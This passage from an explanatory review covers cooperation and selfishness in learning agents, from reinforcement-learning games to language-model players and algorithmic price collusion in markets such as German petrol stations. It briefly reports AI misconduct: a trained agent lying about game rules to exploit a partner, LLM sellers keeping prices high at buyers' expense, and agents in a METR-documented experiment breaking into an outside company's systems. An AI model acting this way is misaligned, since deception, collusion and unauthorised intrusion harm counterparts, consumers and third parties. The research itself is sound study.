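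Replacing selfish rewards with shared ones raised the total by 0.06, but the total could have been another 0.13 higher. This suggests that incentives account for only about a third of the gap, though the estimate is rough because sharing rewards changes how hard the game is to learn as well as what the agents are trained to maximize.

Wei and colleagues also trained pairs of agents in Harvest. The total reward rose to a peak and then fell for both selfish pairs and pairs with shared rewards, ending at 0.49 and 0.58 per step respectively, compared with 0.72 for altruism with fairness. The decline of the selfish pairs resembles the collapse that Perolat and colleagues observed, but selfishness may not be the cause, because the pairs with shared rewards also declined, even though this lowered the reward they were trying to maximise. The comparison used only one random seed for each method, so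 it shows that such a decline can occur without selfishness, but not how often it does.

Mohamed and colleagues ran a more direct test in Harvest. They gave agents an extra reward based on a fading total of their own recent points, with no information about anyone else. Each point adds a little to the reward at every later step, so every apple is worth more by nearly the same factor and the best selfish behaviour hardly changes. Yet the group's total rose from 211 to 302, the poorest agent's payoff rose from 28 to 31, and the average apple was eaten at step 108 instead of step 46. Nash welfare reached 42, the highest of any learner they tried in Harvest. The ordinary selfish agents had therefore missed an outcome that was better for them as well as for the group. But 302 is far below the 657 agents achieved when they valued the others' actual rewards, so incentives also matter in this game.

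When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up, its benefit disappeared, and the same happened with envy in Harvest. The agents still disliked the same inequalities, but they could no longer connect the penalty with the behaviour that had caused it. Inequity aversion therefore worked partly because it gave agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise have shown up in their own payoffs only much later.

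## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a social dilemma from a written description of the rules. Some researchers train a model by reinforcement learning on its payoffs in the dilemma, which makes it a learner like those in the earlier sections. Most instead prompt a finished model, trained on other tasks, to play. A prompted model can react to earlier rounds, but its payoffs never change the model, so its behaviour mostly reflects its previous training and the wording of the prompt. Only the experiments that use reinforcement learning directly test how learning from one's own payoff affects a group.

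### Models trained inside the dilemma

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trains small open models from several families in three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but with the actions called A and B so that the models are less likely to recognise the game. In the second, the players divide hats, books and balls, and each type is worth 1 or 10 per item to each player. The players simultaneously say how many items they want to keep, and if they claim more than there are, they receive items in proportion to their claims.

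The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player holds a rock, paper or scissors hand that the other cannot see. They divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they claim. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average payoff of 27.5. If they give all the coins to the player who values them more, the average payoff is 50.

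In ordinary training, a model played against copies of itself, and each side learned only from its own reward. Every model ended up with the payoffs of mutual selfishness in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them earned more at the start of training than at the end. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about their hands and then claim every coin. Both players were worse off as a result, each earning 1 instead of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 27.5 instead of about 50 in Trust-and-Split.

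The researchers also trained cooperative agents by rewarding them for the sum of both players' payoffs. Matching the finished agents allows the swap comparison. These are average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Partner | Cooperative agent earns | Partner earns | Selfish agent earns | Partner earns | Change in total from selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 17.5 | −31.7 |
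| Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 | −13.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 37.1 | 44.9 | 30.0 | 26.2 | −25.8 |

Against a cooperative partner, the selfish agent gains only 0.7 and the partner loses 32.4. A cooperative agent already gets all the coins when they are worth 10 each to it, so by being selfish it would add only some coins worth 1 each to it and 10 each to its partner. A player gains more from exploitation in the game with hats, books and balls, where one who always claims everything gains about 14 against a cooperator, who loses about 60.

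The last row of the table uses Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that Duque and colleagues applied to their simulated economy. In ordinary training, a move becomes more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that the player earned more from that point on than in parallel games with the same random draws. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's own advantage with

own advantage now + β × γ × partner's advantage now × (discounted sum of own earlier advantages)

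where β sets the strength of the extra term. In the prisoner's dilemma, β was 0.5 and γ was 0.9. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier advantage was 2, in the previous round, the discounted sum is 1.8 and the result is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so cooperating becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the result is −3.43, and cooperating becomes less likely. The resulting behaviour is much like tit-for-tat.

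Two of these agents earned 2.96 each per round in the prisoner's dilemma and 41.6 each in Trust-and-Split. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. A selfish agent lowers its own payoff by 7.1 when it plays against one of them, because they retaliate.

The researchers then froze one player and trained a new selfish agent against it. When the frozen player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks, when it held scissors against rock, was to insist that scissors beat rock and ask for the coins. Each coin it won this way gave it 1 point and took 10 from GPT-OSS-120B, so the lie also lowered their combined score. Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result, though in a single run. But when the frozen player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the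 new agent learned to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same in Coins with much simpler networks.

Advantage Alignment sometimes fails. In both splitting games, two of eight runs ended in selfish play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, although the trained agent does not need it. All the games had only two players.

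### Reasoning models and free-riding

Research on prompted models covers larger groups. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, one of the first simulations, in which five copies of a model harvest a shared resource, talk to each other, and try to keep it from running out. Only the largest models ever succeeded, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. When the resource collapses, all five agents lose their future harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that the agents may be unable to predict the long-term consequences of their harvests, so selfishness may not be the cause of the collapse. The same ambiguity arises with learners in Harvest.

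Companies then began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes models more selfish. They used a one-round public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. Each model made the choice 100 times:

| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
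|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same with extended thinking | 93 |

Some of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

Groups of four, formed from GPT-4o and o1 agents, then played ten rounds, told only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals must leave out the money players kept, because doubling contributions can at most double a group's money, and the GPT-4o total is more than five times the o1 total. If the kept money is included, a group that contributes 20% of the time earns about 60% as much as one that always contributes.

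In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners. The partners responded by contributing less, while o1 contributed somewhat more than at the start. Groups with more o1 players had lower totals, and Li and Shirado conclude that the loss of cooperation eventually lowered individual earnings too. o1 would have earned more in a group that cooperated, even though its rank within its own group makes it look like a successful exploiter.

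In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) added punishments and rewards. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group. Agents also had 20 tokens for sanctions, and each token could add 1 to another agent's payoff or subtract 3 from it. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

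If nobody contributes or punishes, each agent ends a round with 40 tokens. Each token contributed raises the group's total by 0.6, and rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so the average payoff without punishment would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. The table compares this figure with what some of the models earned.

| Model | Average contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff |
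|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 69% of cases. But contributions explain only part of the difference in payoffs. Each punishment token lowers the total payoff by 4, counting the token spent and the 3 taken away. In a single run at high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o but earned less than the 40 that universal free-riding would have given, apparently because its copies punished each other so much. GPT-4o earned the most despite contributing less than Llama, because it never punished.

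All seven agents in a group were copies of one model, so these averages measure how much the whole group lost. They do not show whether free riders within a group earned more than contributors.

### Newer models

The 2025 pattern no longer holds generally. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to each maximise their own points, then tested them in four one-round dilemmas with two or three players. The modern models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

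Tewolde and colleagues scaled payoffs so that universal defection gives 0 and universal cooperation gives 1. The average over all pairings was 0.07. GPT-5.2 earned 0.14, while GPT-4o earned −0.13, which is worse than universal defection. The defectors therefore gained from GPT-4o's cooperation, but they encountered so little of it that their payoffs stayed close to 0.

These results depend on the instruction to maximise points. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the rules, the history of play and neutral option labels. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it used reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and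 without reasoning differed by only half a percentage point.

Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and under 5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on how its partners play. Affonso measured cooperation rather than group payoffs.

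*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) proposes that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated incentives reward, which is defection in a one-round dilemma but may be cooperation in a game with retaliation. The results of Tewolde and colleagues fit this well. When their models played repeatedly with the same partners and an 80% chance of another round, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59, even though the models were still told to maximise their own points. It rose to 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than other models did.

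However, this explanation is incomplete. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, even though both faced the same stated payoffs.

### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

A model may cooperate out of a habit that has little to do with anyone's welfare. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with five recent models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the group falls short, there is a probability p that everyone loses their remaining units.

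If p is 0.9, members of a group that contributes nothing expect to keep 4 units each, much less than the 20 they would keep by reaching the target. If p is 0.1, they expect to keep 36 each by contributing nothing, more than they would keep by reaching the target. The group therefore benefits from contributing only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing only loses money. At p = 0.1, this apparent cooperation lowers everyone's expected payoff by 16 units, even though no player is selfish. Several models could work out which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

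The researchers also placed one model among five scripted players. If those players always contribute 4, they reach the target on their own, and anything the model adds benefits nobody. Every model still contributed something. Concern for the group cannot explain these contributions, so the models' contributions at high risk are also weak evidence of such concern.

In the experiments, mixed groups also often failed because a single agent fell short in the last round, though groups that had contributed more than necessary could absorb the shortfall. If five players contribute exactly 20 each and the sixth skips its final contribution of 2, the pool reaches only 118. At p = 0.9, the sixth player's expected payoff then drops from 20 to 2.2 and each of the others' from 20 to 2, so the defector hurts itself too but still does slightly better than its partners.

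Behaviour in the last round also helps separate strategic cooperation from habit. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. A player interested only in its own payoff would do the same among partners who reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Cooperating in the last round gives up some payoff, which benefits a partner who has cooperated but can also reward one who defects.

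### Prompts and familiar games

Small changes in a prompt can affect cooperation more than the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other games, changing one detail at a time. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. Asking a third model to reason step by step lowered its rate from 100% to about 1%.

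Rewording that kept the information the same usually had little effect. It produced a significant shift in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told or how they were set up. Some changes of the second kind should matter. For example, two models stopped cooperating entirely when the prompt described them as self-interested, which effectively gave them a different goal. Similarly, Huynh and colleagues found that replacing words such as "disaster" with neutral ones did not stop models from contributing at zero risk, but telling them that only their own cash mattered reduced these contributions in most models.

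Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether their results held when they varied the rules of the game and rewrote the prompt as a story. Llama-3.3-70B still tended to sustain cooperation, and o1-mini still tended to defect. These checks covered only those two models, so they provide less evidence about the others.

Models may also have been trained on thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and could reproduce a typical answer regardless of the payoffs in the prompt. Neutral labels hide the game's name, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are nearly as recognisable. A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong.

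Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, so a player should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Another began to reject offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the original game. A third accepted everything, including offers of 10. Models that miss such a plain incentive can hardly be treated as selfish players in a dilemma, whichever move they make. However, most of the models were small, so the result may not hold for the most capable ones.

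These objections are much weaker against the experiments that trained models in the dilemma itself. A habit or a memorised answer may affect how a model plays at first, but several families of models reached the same selfish payoffs once they were trained on those payoffs.

### When users copy what pays

Prompted models do not learn from their payoffs. But if users switch to whichever model or instruction earns the most, the population of agents changes in a way that resembles learning.

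Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with 512 users and three recent models. Each model had written hundreds of strategies in advance, half under instructions such as "selfish" and half under ones such as "altruistic". Users played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table gives collective welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

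| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions. Each user could expect to earn more by switching to them, but together the switches left nearly everyone worse off. Small groups did better, partly because in some of them every user had altruistic instructions, and these groups earned enough that others copied them.

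In the public goods game, larger groups also gave each player a smaller return on their own contribution. The multiplier stayed at 2 whatever the group's size, as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, so a player who contributed 1 got back only 0.03 in a group of 64. Groups made up entirely of the strategies Gemini produced under selfish instructions still kept a fairly high total payoff in this game, because those strategies often cooperated until near the end.

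Which model spreads can also depend on whom users compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their models would spread if agents imitated higher earners. When the whole population was one group of six, the model that contributed least took over, because the player who contributes least in a group always earns the most, even if it has caused the group to fail. The group also failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, agents could also copy members of successful groups. At moderate and high risk, the model that contributed exactly its equal share spread instead.

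Selection by payoff can increase cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues let the higher-earning models spread in repeated games, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In one-round dilemmas, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared. The models that spread in the repeated games cooperated with each other and did not let defectors profit. Groups in these games had two or three players, who could see exactly who had defected. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, players learned only how many others had cooperated, so in a group of 64 they could not single out a defector.

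## Learning systems in real markets and other deployments

In the experiments described so far, everyone affected by the game was also a player, so the players' total payoff included everyone. In a market, the sellers' total payoff leaves out the buyers. Sellers face a repeated social dilemma because each can earn more by undercutting the others, but they all earn more if none of them does than if they all do. When sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, buyers pay more.

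### Whose payoffs count

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs 2 per unit, and each charges either 4 or 6. Twelve buyers each want one unit and go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Eight of them would pay up to 8, and the other four up to 5. A buyer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

| Prices | Shops earn | Shops' total | Buyers' total gain | Total for everyone |
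|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 12 each | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| One charges 4, the other 6 | 24 and 0 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Both charge 6 | 16 each | 32 | 16 | 48 |

Charging 4 is better for a shop whatever the other does, but both shops prefer 16 each to 12 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both move from the low price to the high one, their combined profit rises by 8 and the buyers lose 20, so the total for everyone falls by 12. This loss comes from the four buyers who stop buying a product that they each value at 5 and that costs 2 to supply. If they had kept buying, the higher price would only have moved money from buyers to shops, and collective welfare, measured as the sum of payoffs, would have stayed the same however much the buyers lost.

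Counting the buyers also changes how we judge a selfish learner. A shop that undercuts a rival charging 6 gains 8 while the rival loses 16, which is exploitation if only the shops count. But the buyers gain 20, so the combined payoff of shops and buyers rises by 12.

Outsiders can also lose when agents help each other at their own expense. In a 2026 cybersecurity experiment described in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), agents with separate tasks began to work as a group. The research organisation METR documented cases of agents giving up their own chances of success to help the group. Some of the agents also broke into an outside company's systems.

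### Learning sellers in the laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that learners can keep prices high. In a simulated market, two Q-learners sold similar products. Each period, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time, based only on the previous period's prices. They gave future profits a high weight (a discount factor of 0.95) and gradually stopped exploring. They had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

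The competitive price in this market, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' total profit, is about 1.93. The learners usually settled on prices between these two. In the main experiment, they earned 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought over competitive pricing, and they earned between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

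The harm to buyers can be calculated from the demand formula. When both learners settled on the same price, 1.78 was one of the most common. Compared with the competitive price, a price of 1.78 raises the sellers' total profit by 0.20 per period and lowers the buyers' gain by about 0.27, so the total for everyone falls by about 0.07.

As in other social dilemmas, cooperation was weaker in larger groups, which here benefits buyers. Three sellers gained 64% of the extra profit and four gained 56%. Part of the decline may come from poorer learning, because adding sellers makes the Q-table much larger. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, their share rose to about 75%.

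To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it. Learners with no memory of past prices could not retaliate, and they charged close to the competitive price. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to sustain high prices by punishing undercutting.

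With average settings, the sellers' learning took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms could carry out even a small part of this training in a live market.

### Retaliation or incomplete learning?

High prices can also persist because sellers have never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes this explanation to Abada and Lambin and shows how prices can lock in once learners stop experimenting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not keep prices high.

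Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the two explanations on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market. They found the same high prices and reaction to a forced price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they froze the learners' policies and tested them further, the reaction looked much less like punishment.

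When one seller was forced to raise its price instead of cutting it, the other usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut, and then both returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this pattern. In nine pairs out of ten, the two policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so in those pairs the return after an undercut was bound to happen.

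Next, they calculated the best long-term plan against each partner's frozen policy, taking the partner's reactions into account. The sellers had never found this plan, which would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy did not increase profit.

When each learner faced a new partner from a different training run, the gap between the average price and the competitive price shrank by 80%. The learners also failed to cooperate with a scripted seller that started with a high price and would permanently switch to the competitive price if undercut. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it.

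These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the sellers had learned a general strategy of retaliation. However, Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their runs, each seller was playing a best reply to the other at the prices they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the kinds of departure that each study considered. Training length also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million steps. When they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4% but did not disappear, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

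The cause of high prices makes no difference to what buyers pay now. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes an argument that the harm comes from the high prices themselves, whatever policies or learning algorithms produce them. But the cause does affect what better software would do. If sellers are missing profitable undercuts, better learners should compete harder and prices should fall. If retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, better learners will keep prices high. In the shared-resource games of the earlier sections, poor learning often hurt the players themselves, but here it may let sellers earn more than they would under competition.

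### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without the long training that Q-learners need. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They prompted each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. The copies saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and both soon charged more than the competitive price.

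The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, the sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly level. When it instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones did not lower prices further, although a seller that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut its rivals.

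The models also wrote plans for the next period, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's plan with a warning about price wars, and deleted its other notes. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a plan to undercut instead lowered prices by about as much. These warnings therefore seem to explain part of the high prices, but probably not most of them. Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79, again far above the competitive level.

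Competing firms may use different models, however. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies with little or no reasoning. Four copies of Claude gained 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, four copies of Gemini gained 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek gained 24%. Four copies of GPT gained none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and too many buyers left.

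Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to bring the sellers more extra profit than expected from the single-model markets. But Gemini earned less than DeepSeek or Claude when they shared a market, because they charged a few cents less and it rarely retaliated. When Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different prompts, the copy that charged more also earned less than the other. Rivals can therefore exploit a seller that keeps its prices high, even while all the sellers gain at the buyers' expense.

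### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so the study had detailed price data. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it.

The researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. As Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain in a summary of the study, they used four signs:

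- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in summer 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

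Adopters might have had higher margins for other reasons, such as better managers. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. A brand's headquarters might subsidise the software, and that decision should not depend on any one station's circumstances.

By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. Better forecasts of costs or demand should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests the software weakened competition.

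In an earlier working paper with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave more detail on markets with two stations. When both stations adopted pricing software, the average price rose by 4 euro cents per litre. Margins began to increase only about a year after both had adopted, which would fit software that learns gradually. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. If a rival matches every cut at once, undercutting attracts few extra customers.

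The study's weakest point is that it has to infer which stations adopted the software. The working paper used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated an average margin increase of 9%. The average effect therefore depends heavily on how the researchers identify adopters, but the increase in markets where every station adopted was almost the same in both versions. A brand might also have changed its general pricing policy when it bought the software, in which case the study would attribute both effects to the software.

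Even if the inference is right, the stations may not have used reinforcement learning. A fixed rule that matched every price cut could have similar effects. Clark and Ershov also point out that nobody knows whether competing stations bought the same program. If they did, its supplier could have combined their data and coordinated their prices, which is different from separate learners discovering high prices. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the stations' brands or the software companies.

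Human decisions may limit the effect of pricing algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a laboratory market could let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm was capable of keeping prices high, but the experiment found only limited evidence that prices rose as a result. Some participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm, and some undercut competitors who used it, which discouraged further adoption.

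### What observation cannot settle

The swap comparison is rarely possible in a real market. Researchers cannot observe the same German town in 2017 both with and without the software. The nearest substitute is to compare it with a town where stations did not adopt the software, but that town may differ in other ways that affect prices.

Outsiders usually cannot see which objective a program was given either. A firm might set its software to maximise this month's profit, long-run profit or market share, and managers can impose price limits. A high price could result from any of these choices, so it does not show whether the program learned to cooperate with its rivals. The same uncertainty applies to the agents METR studied. A sociologist quoted by i24NEWS suggests that their self-sacrifice could come from training to be agreeable, from human examples of solidarity, or from rewards for group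 success.

Market data also show only what sellers did in the situations that arose, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out is not enough to identify the mechanism behind high prices. Their tests required copies of the sellers' policies that they could freeze, disturb and pair with new partners. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could similarly test pricing programs in simulated markets, but firms seldom voluntarily give the access this would require.

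The missing information matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication between firms. According to Clark and Ershov, firms break competition law if they agree to use software to fix prices, but in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not, even if the firms' programs then arrive at high prices without communicating. Plaintiffs need evidence of such an agreement. In the United States, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

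Governments can also regulate the software directly, but PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November that a federal court had blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting. Federal prosecutors have meanwhile put more responsibility on the firms. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.
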